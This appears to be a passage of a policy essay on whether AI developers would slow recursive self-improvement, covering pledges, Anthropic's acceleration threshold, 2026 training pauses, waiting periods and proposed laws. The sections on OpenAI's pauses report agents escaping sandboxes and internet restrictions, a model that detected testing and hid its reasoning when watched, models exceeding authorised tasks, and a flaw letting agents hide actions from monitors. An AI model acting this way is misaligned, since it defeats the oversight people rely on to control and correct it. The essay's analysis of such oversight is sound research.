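|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Nobody stops |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | One developer stops alone |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 | Two stop, and the other three continue |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five stop, one after another |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, but all sign an agreement to stop on the same day | All five stop together |

Anthropic's condition corresponds to a 4. If every developer made the same pledge, all of them could sincerely want a joint pause, yet none would ever begin one. None would have broken the pledge, because its condition would never have been met.

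Developers could break this deadlock in two ways. Some could ask for less, as in the fourth row. Irving, for example, proposes that a company stop for a fixed period and resume if nobody followed, which would limit what it lost by going first. Alternatively, developers could agree on a date, so that none has to move before the rest. They would need a list of who must take part, a definition of slowing down and a way to check one another. In its June statement, Anthropic acknowledges most of these needs but doesn't specify which developers count as "near" the frontier. If the term includes Chinese companies seven months behind, a refusal by any one of them would release every American company from its pledge.

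A conditional pledge is also more credible from some developers than from others. In the two-developer game, a company that doesn't greatly mind losing would keep its pledge without being forced, while one that minds more would race ahead once its rival had stopped. Both could make the same pledge beforehand, so outsiders can't tell from the pledge alone which kind of company made it.

Anthropic's prospectus does not resolve this uncertainty. According to thezvi, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but thinks the rest of its plan to pace AI progress would be useful only if the whole industry adopted it. He also reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors have therefore invested in a plan that a joint slowdown would delay.

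### One threshold in practice

Anthropic has already defined its test for "dramatic acceleration", carried out an assessment under it and gone through outside review. In March 2025, it split its original AI research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It revised the test again in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

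The July revision settled how Anthropic's threshold applies when progress becomes harder. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that a company would move at half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the company's speed, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, while progress in this case is steady and may well remain so. This reading of the threshold's purpose is defensible, but it lets a company depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering any new measures. The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's next risk report.

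The evidence behind the earlier assessments was weak. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low. Its models had already passed most of the company's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the survey's size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

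Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, found that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

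Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the "early warning threshold", although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

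A factor of 1.97 is too close to 2 for any available measurement to show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The confidence interval of METR's later estimate extended well to either side of 2. With that much uncertainty, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If Anthropic had needed to show that it was below 2 before continuing, it could not have done so. Under its policy, however, new measures begin only when the company itself determines that it has reached the threshold.

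Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on the baseline. The company must find that its pace is double both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. On METR's central figures for October, Anthropic is moving at just under double its earlier pace and only about 1.6 times its estimated pace without AI. Yet Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the policy and her colleagues' assessment, wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi.

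Anthropic's position then changed across successive versions of its share prospectus, which Zinner compared. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

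A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes. This rule is sensible because test scores show faster progress only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for them acts too late. But outsiders with access can examine past scores far more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR leave forecasts for future models out of its public assessment.

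The determination's effect on the rest of the policy is also unclear. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a significantly redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that this requirement does not yet apply. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", but applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

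thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a frontier developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The November determination counts partly against him, since Anthropic declared the threshold met when its data still allowed it to deny this. But the declaration was less costly than it would have been under the old policy. It committed Anthropic to security research, logging, alignment tests and reporting, much of which the company had already planned, and did not require it to slow down. A company finds it easier to admit that it has crossed a line if it doesn't have to stop there.

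Legal pressure may have mattered more than the safety policy. American companies that sell shares can be sued if they mislead investors about important risks, whereas Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic acknowledged in the same prospectus that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect.

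Outside reviewers can test a company's judgement only on terms the company accepts. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any passage from it. It did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. For a full review under its policy, Anthropic must show the reviewers an almost unredacted report and let them publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Reviewers with that access could check the forecasts behind the determination, but Anthropic would still decide whether to continue. On 5 November, in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

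## What developers have done when restraint was costly

A company's conduct is better evidence of restraint than its promises, if it gave something up by holding back. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models, paused training and delayed a new model. Most of the information below comes from the companies themselves.

| Case | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Reported cost | What it slowed | What outsiders could confirm |
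|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | The model's hacking ability | About 4 months | Part of a lead | Release | Partners could test the model |
| OpenAI's first training pause | A security incident | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" | Part of the loop | Little beyond OpenAI's own figures |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Another incident | 11 days | Not stated | Most frontier research | Little; OpenAI announced the end three weeks late |
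| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Until a successor came out in November | Not stated | Release | That the model did not appear |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments | Incidents during testing | Several weeks | Staff time | Part of the loop | A disclosure to investors |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident | At least 6 weeks | Possible loss of revenue and ground | The next model | A disclosure to investors |
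| Anthropic's waiting period | No incident | 14 days per model | Probably small | The loop | Nothing so far |

### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic finished training a Mythos-class model in February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Amodei. In between, the company gave access to a small group of partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences against hackers. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had at first withheld entirely from the public.

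Four months is a long time to withhold a model, since the median leader on Epoch AI's index keeps first place for about seven weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. The company had also delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost a week in February 2025 to test whether it could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was then closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

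Delaying Mythos cost Anthropic sales but did little to slow its research, because its staff were already using the model and reported large productivity gains. As thezvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos #3*, any effect on later models would take another few months to appear. Withholding the model may even have protected Anthropic's lead in capability, since most rivals could not train on its outputs.

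Anthropic may also have had too few chips to sell the model widely. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that scarce compute probably influenced the decision. A few days before announcing Mythos, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with certain outside agent programs, and its website was having frequent outages. If Anthropic could not have served many customers anyway, it gave up less revenue than four months of lost sales would suggest.

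The security concern was still probably genuine. thezvi believed Anthropic because it had publicly demonstrated many of the flaws the model found, and because the large technology and security firms working with the company would soon have exposed a false claim. These partners could confirm that the model was good at hacking, but not how much Anthropic lost by withholding it.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

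On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its models during training, after a security incident involving its agents. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

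Two weeks is short even compared with the narrow leads among American developers. At the usual pace, two weeks of progress adds about half a point on Epoch AI's index, too little to distinguish from ordinary revisions.

In September, OpenAI also published data on how it used its chips. On 7 August it had further restricted work with Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute covered by the data, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

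The researchers had moved much of their work to less capable models. That made the work safer, but a training method developed on a weaker model may later improve a stronger one. Restricting one model therefore slows a self-improvement loop much less than the drop in that model's compute suggests. OpenAI concludes that debates about pacing should also cover how companies use the compute that a restriction frees.

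The new safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If a developer monitored all its work this way, a fixed stock of chips would do about 17% less of that work. Using the earlier estimate that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead, this would be a one-time loss of slightly less than one month. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs in this way.

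OpenAI ended the pause without settling whether Astra was safe. Outside testers found that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause had given the company time to repair its research systems, which is easier than showing that a model has the right aims.

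The second pause began after an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the suspension would last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them. ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. This pause slowed the loop more directly than the first because it also covered the agents that OpenAI's researchers use.

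Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how long its training pause would last or exactly which models it covered. The article quoted Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, who wondered whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the problem and resume training as fast as it could.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after a pause that it counted as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws they used. It abandoned training the model involved in the September incident.

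OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did would not have known for three weeks that OpenAI had resumed. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

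The September incident also tested whether OpenAI could stop a run quickly. In August the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically when the alarm came, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A developer that wants to restrain a fast self-improvement loop will need to stop runs more quickly.

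Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI published its safety report on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers probably waited two to seven weeks longer for a new model. Giving up a finished product is a sacrifice, but OpenAI could still use the model in its own research.

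### Anthropic's paused environments and postponed model

Anthropic also had incidents in 2026 in which its models reached external computer systems during tests. It suspended some security evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. The pause covered only the riskier environments, so researchers could continue other training.

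Anthropic's delay of its next model is a more interesting case because no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the large run that produces a new base model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

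Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress, because its other research has continued and a later run can use better methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run that started six weeks later would be about 14% more efficient.

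Transferring staff may slow Anthropic's research more than the postponement itself. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to security, monitoring and alignment. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The reassigned staff have set up restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Some of this work protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so it would have been worth doing even without a safety motive.

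Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The public does not know how long the delay lasted or how many employees had access in the meantime. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has kept a finished model from some of its own staff. Such a delay could slow the loop of AI improving AI more than withholding the same model from customers.

### Fourteen days per model

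On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait voluntarily, and Häggström criticizes the company for this.

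Häggström calculates 84 extra days over six generations of models by assuming that no progress happens during each 14-day wait, but researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast, each wait sets the company back by 14 × (1 − 1/k) days.

| Gain in research speed from the new model | Delay per generation | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
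| 10% (k = 1.1) | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 50% (k = 1.5) | 4.7 days | 28 days |
| 100% (k = 2) | 7 days | 42 days |
| No progress at all without the new model | 14 days | 84 days |

Anthropic gives up almost nothing by following the rule in a partial loop where each model is only somewhat more useful than the last. It gives up even less if it would have tested the model before giving it to staff anyway.

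The rule would have a much greater effect on a full loop. If a system could produce a better successor in two days, adding a 14-day wait to each generation would cut the number of generations a year from about 180 to about 23. That fits Amodei's stated purpose of keeping a new model from starting on its successor immediately. But such a loop would also put the company under the greatest pressure to drop the rule, because a rival without such a rule could go through seven generations during each wait.

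Nobody outside Anthropic is known to be checking whether it keeps the rule. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work and has not promised to publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, since a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could do both. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic with access to the logs could check the easy cases and debate the others.

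### The other developers

Other developers have reported much less restraint. The day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos, Meta released Muse Spark, which ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index. A model that far behind the leading models was unlikely to raise the same security concerns, so its release is weak evidence of what Meta would do with a model like Mythos. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

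*Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Google restricted early access to the model. But Google's rapid Gemini 4 releases in October and November showed no sign of a slowdown. Exame reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have had failures similar to OpenAI's, but neither company has announced a training pause in response.

In September, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. His company xAI had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Nine days after that release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model, as Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). Neither xAI nor the main Chinese developers appear to have announced a comparable pause.

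These releases don't prove that the companies would refuse to hold back. A company can release a finished model while it pauses the training of the next one, as Anthropic has done, and a company that reports little might not disclose a pause. But nobody can count an undisclosed pause as evidence of restraint, and it gives rivals no reason to stop.

### What the delays prove

Tech Trenches doubts that the postponement of Anthropic's next model shows much restraint. Outsiders cannot check the schedule or the company's judgement of when the model is ready, and Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models, which Amodei says has led to "costly delays".

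Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard six weeks as a serious loss. They may also have been buying because a large index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day.

The AI policy researcher Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic more broadly, according to 新智元. He listed its conduct over the past year, including about $500 billion of computing deals, the growing share of research that Claude leads, and changes to its safety commitments, and argued that Anthropic's employees would have taken the same conduct by OpenAI as proof of recklessness. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or time. They included delaying Mythos and turning away firms under Chinese control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Refusing those customers cost Anthropic revenue but did not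 slow its research.

The best evidence that Anthropic postponed its next model is its prospectus. In it, the company told investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A false statement there could lead to lawsuits, which is why even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. The company also disclosed the delay before the November start date had passed, so it did not invent the explanation after missing that date.

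The prospectus is weaker evidence of the motive. Chips might have arrived late, or preparations might have taken longer than planned, and Anthropic could then have used the extra time for security. The reason it gave investors in October was also narrower: protecting its weights and intellectual property, which any company would want to do. It added alignment when it gave the public its reasons in November.

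The Mythos delay is stronger evidence than the postponed base model that Anthropic will give up revenue, because everyone could see that Mythos was missing from the market. Neither case shows that the company would give up its place in a race to automate AI research. Anthropic kept using Mythos internally, and it is postponing its next base model while its newest products are at or near the top of the public rankings.

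OpenAI's two pauses interrupted research more directly, but the company had selfish reasons for both. After a public security failure, a developer that carries on as before risks another one, along with lawsuits, lost customers and government action. In a self-improvement loop, there might be no incident to prompt a pause, because each new model could pass its tests even if the models were gradually acquiring aims that nobody intended.

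### How likely restraint is

No one appears to have published a probability that a developer would hold back a self-improving system. Forecasts of the full loop don't include one. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, for example, applies only if developers don't deliberately slow down. The estimates below are therefore rough, and cover three kinds of restraint that people often confuse.

OpenAI has paused training twice after public incidents, and Anthropic has paused some of its training once. A simple rule for small samples adds one imaginary pause and one imaginary case without a pause. Three pauses in three cases then give a probability of 4/5, or 80%, that a developer will pause for weeks after an incident. If the failures at Google DeepMind and Meta count as two cases without a pause, the probability falls to 4/7, or 57%. About 80% is reasonable for OpenAI and Anthropic, and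 perhaps 50% for other frontier developers. Both estimates apply only to public incidents, since a company has less reason to stop if nobody knows what happened.

**A pause of months without an incident.** No frontier developer is known to have stopped its frontier training for three months or more without being made to by an incident, a law or an agreement. For five developers over the past three years, or fifteen developer-years, the same rule puts the chance of such a pause at about 6% per developer per year. For Anthropic, 10% is plausible, because it has postponed one large run without an incident and says it may wait longer. The figure should not be much higher, because Anthropic kept releasing products and doing other research, and it now has public shareholders.

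No developer has refused full recursive self-improvement while a rival pursued it, because nobody is known to have been able to run the full loop. Amodei calls it dangerous for any company to do. On the same day as his November essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but Tech Trenches notes that they set no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. But Anthropic's binding commitments don't cover a close race with a careless rival, and its business plan depends on closing the loop. If a rival had visibly let AI take over the direction of its research, the chance that a given developer able to do the same would refuse for six months is perhaps 15%. With so little evidence, anything from 5% to 35% would be defensible.

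New evidence should substantially change the last estimate only if a company that would give in under pressure would be unlikely to act the same way. A company that would refuse the full loop and one that would give in might both announce a six-week delay. If the first is 1.2 times as likely to do so, the estimate rises from 15% to under 18%. An action that the first is five times as likely to take would raise it to about 47%.

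Such actions might include the following:

- A developer continues a pause after a rival has overtaken it.
- Anthropic keeps a much better model out of capability research for months, and an embedded evaluator confirms this from the logs.
- A company says in advance what evidence would end a pause, then extends the pause because it does not have that evidence.
- A rival adopts a waiting period of its own without a law that requires it.

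The estimate should fall if Anthropic starts its postponed run in January without meeting the standards it set, or shortens its waiting period when a competitor pulls ahead. It should also fall if a developer again releases a model its testers could not judge to be safe, or lets AI approve its own experiments because human review has become too slow.

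## Rules that would bind every developer in a country

A developer that would race against an unrestrained rival might still accept a law that restrained both. In the two-developer game, a company that greatly minds losing (e = 0.8) gains 0.13 by racing against a careful rival. A law can cancel that gain by punishing whoever races, but the penalty must be larger than the gain because some violations go unnoticed. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 0.52, about half the value of a safe win.

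If a law also slows a company and its domestic rivals by the same amount, a company that was three months ahead of them stays three months ahead. Companies that obey still lose time and revenue, and foreign developers remain free to continue. Amodei welcomes voluntary initiatives but argues that one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

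### The proposed speed limit

Amodei's November essay outlines a law in five parts. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The other two parts are a waiting period and capability thresholds that a developer could not pass until its safeguards had caught up.

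The waiting period would work in four steps:

1. A developer finishes training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities".
2. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, it may not use that model to make future frontier models more capable.
3. During the wait it could probably still use the model for alignment, security and safety work, under what Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises as "likely narrow exceptions".
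4. A qualified agency may lengthen the wait substantially. For the capability thresholds, Amodei suggests the AI safety body at NIST, the US standards agency.

Tech Trenches points out that the speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee, so whoever drafts it will have to settle several questions. One is which existing models a new model must significantly outperform before the wait applies. If the wait covered only models that beat everyone else's, it would favour followers. Under a 60-day wait, a leader three months ahead would start using its new model for research two months late. A follower whose model only matched an existing one could use it immediately, which would cut the leader's advantage in research tools from three months to one.

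A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law defined "significantly" as a 10% gain, a developer could train a series of models that each improved on the last by 5%, and more than double its starting level in 15 steps without ever waiting. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The law would also need to define when training ends, since developers often keep training a model after they begin using it.

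### How much time the wait would add

The simplest estimate of the total delay multiplies the wait by the number of generations. Over six generations, a 60-day wait would add 360 days and a 90-day wait would add 540. Like Häggström's estimate of 84 days for Anthropic's voluntary wait, these totals assume that all progress stops during each wait and that no backlog of unused advances builds up.

In practice, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would shorten the delay, as it does for Anthropic's own wait. The table applies the same formula to the longer waits over six generations.

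| Gain in research speed from each new model | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (k = 1.1) | 33 days | 49 days |
| 50% (k = 1.5) | 120 days | 180 days |
| 100% (k = 2) | 180 days | 270 days |
| Fivefold (k = 5) | 288 days | 432 days |
| No progress without the new model | 360 days | 540 days |

Even these figures may be too high. During the wait, staff could write code and plan experiments for the new model to run on day 61. If the same law required 45 days of government testing before internal use, a 60-day wait that ran alongside the tests would add only 15 days.

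More detailed modelling also gives a delay well below 360 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress could accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research carries on with an AI model that is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two.

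In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones. Full automation of AI research would come a median of about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. He stresses that both figures are highly uncertain. Both also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland belongs to the group whose model Gould and Bostock used, so the two estimates don't independently confirm each other.

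The wait matters most if the loop becomes very fast. If each model could build a better successor in two days, a 60-day wait would cut the number of generations from about 180 a year to six, and a 90-day wait would cut it to four. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor for this reason. In the partial loop of 2026, the wait would mainly give people two or three months to study each model before it helped build the next.

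### Drawing the line in law

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion, in which AI develops its own successor. Neither would be a good basis for a ban. No developer would violate a ban on strong recursion today, and the first violation might be impossible to undo. A ban on weak recursion would outlaw what every frontier developer has done for years. Ball warns that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead to policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI". He points out that the advances in biology or chemistry that create dangers could also produce medicines and materials.

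Amodei agrees that self-improvement covers a wide range of activities, including mundane ones such as writing code to filter data. His waiting period restricts these activities by date instead of by type. During the wait, a developer may not use the new model for any capability research, however closely people supervise it. After the wait, this rule would not stop the model from designing its successor with nobody in charge. The law would therefore need a second rule to keep people in control, and Ball supports such a rule.

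The waiting period also doesn't specify which work counts as improving a future model's capabilities. A draft rule might read, "For 60 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer may not use it to improve the capabilities of a later model." A court could decide whether a use breaks this rule by looking at its purpose or its effect. Lawmakers could instead bar developers from giving the new model access to the code and computers that train later ones.

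| Use of the new model during the wait | Judged by purpose | Judged by effect | Judged by access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bug that keeps crashing a training run | Unclear, since the developer can call it maintenance | Illegal if the run produces a later model | Illegal |
| Ranking twenty proposed experiments | Illegal if the experiments aim at capability | Illegal, but the effect is hard to prove | Legal if a researcher types the question into an ordinary chat |
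| Developing a way to catch reasoning errors, for safety | Legal | Illegal if it also makes later models reason better | Legal on separate computers |

Debugging is the easiest case for an access rule. When Claude traced a mass failure of training jobs in two hours, it saved Anthropic two or three days. Under the rule, the company would give such debugging to its previous model, and would probably lose little by doing so. The rule would need an exception for software that also serves customers, because an outage there could harm people who have nothing to do with AI research.

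Using the model to choose experiments is harder to police, although it is closer to what the rule is meant to prevent. A researcher could get a ranking of possible experiments in one short conversation, and a good ranking might save months of compute. If the developer was already selling the model, the researcher could ask from a personal account. The law would therefore have to cover employees' use of the public product as well as what runs on the company's own systems.

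Safety research creates the most serious conflict. Ball notes that research on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also improve capabilities. A law that restricted research based on its purpose would let companies relabel capability work as safety work, while a law based on effects could stop some of the most useful safety research. A compromise would be to allow the research but keep its results out of later models until the wait ended. The developer could still use a new monitoring method on its present models, but it might have to start its next training run without the method or postpone the run.

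### Evaluators inside the companies

For any of these rules to work, someone has to see how a developer uses its new model. In his September essay, Amodei would give this task to embedded evaluators, who would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under his proposed law, they could be government staff or licensed private organisations. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Amodei says they have since begun work.

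Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but finds that they get less access than employees because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Unlike bank supervisors, these evaluators work under a voluntary arrangement that the companies can end when it becomes inconvenient, and they don't report to an authority that can act on their findings. A law could put them in the same position as bank supervisors.

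An evaluator checking a waiting period would need to know when training ended and which jobs had used the new model. Nobody could read all the records of a company that runs 30,000 agents at once. If 1% of the jobs broke the rule, a random sample of 200 would include at least one violation 87% of the time. If one job in 10,000 did, the chance would fall to 2%. Random checks could expose a company that ignored the rule every day, but they would probably miss a few conversations that settled the direction of the next model. Evaluators would depend on automatic searches of the logs and reports from employees to find those.

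### Competition law, the open letter and the White House Accord

Companies might try to agree on such rules among themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to improve products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

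Neither case involved a danger on the scale that AI developers describe, and companies can often cooperate lawfully on safety standards. But a company's lawyers could not promise that a court would accept the danger of a race as justification for an agreement to stop racing. An agreement on how to test models would carry less legal risk than one on how fast to improve them. A statute would avoid the problem because each company would be obeying the law instead of a deal with its rivals.

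Rivals may lawfully join in asking the government for a law. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, for example, more than a thousand employees asked for government support. Signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, Ball and OpenAI's head of safety, according to thezvi. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. The signatories asked for tools to pace AI development without committing anyone to use them, so people who favour very different laws could sign.

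On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In the two-developer game, the accord may help companies that would be careful if they trusted their rivals, because a public promise makes a rival's caution somewhat more likely. But it is voluntary and carries no penalty, so it does nothing to stop a company that would gain by racing even if its rivals were careful.

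### Laws that already reach internal models

A self-improvement loop can run for months without a release, so a law that applies only to products on the market will not cover it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers internal use. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. But California cannot use the law to block training or impose a wait. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a company such as Anthropic, whose share offering in November was worth $81 billion.

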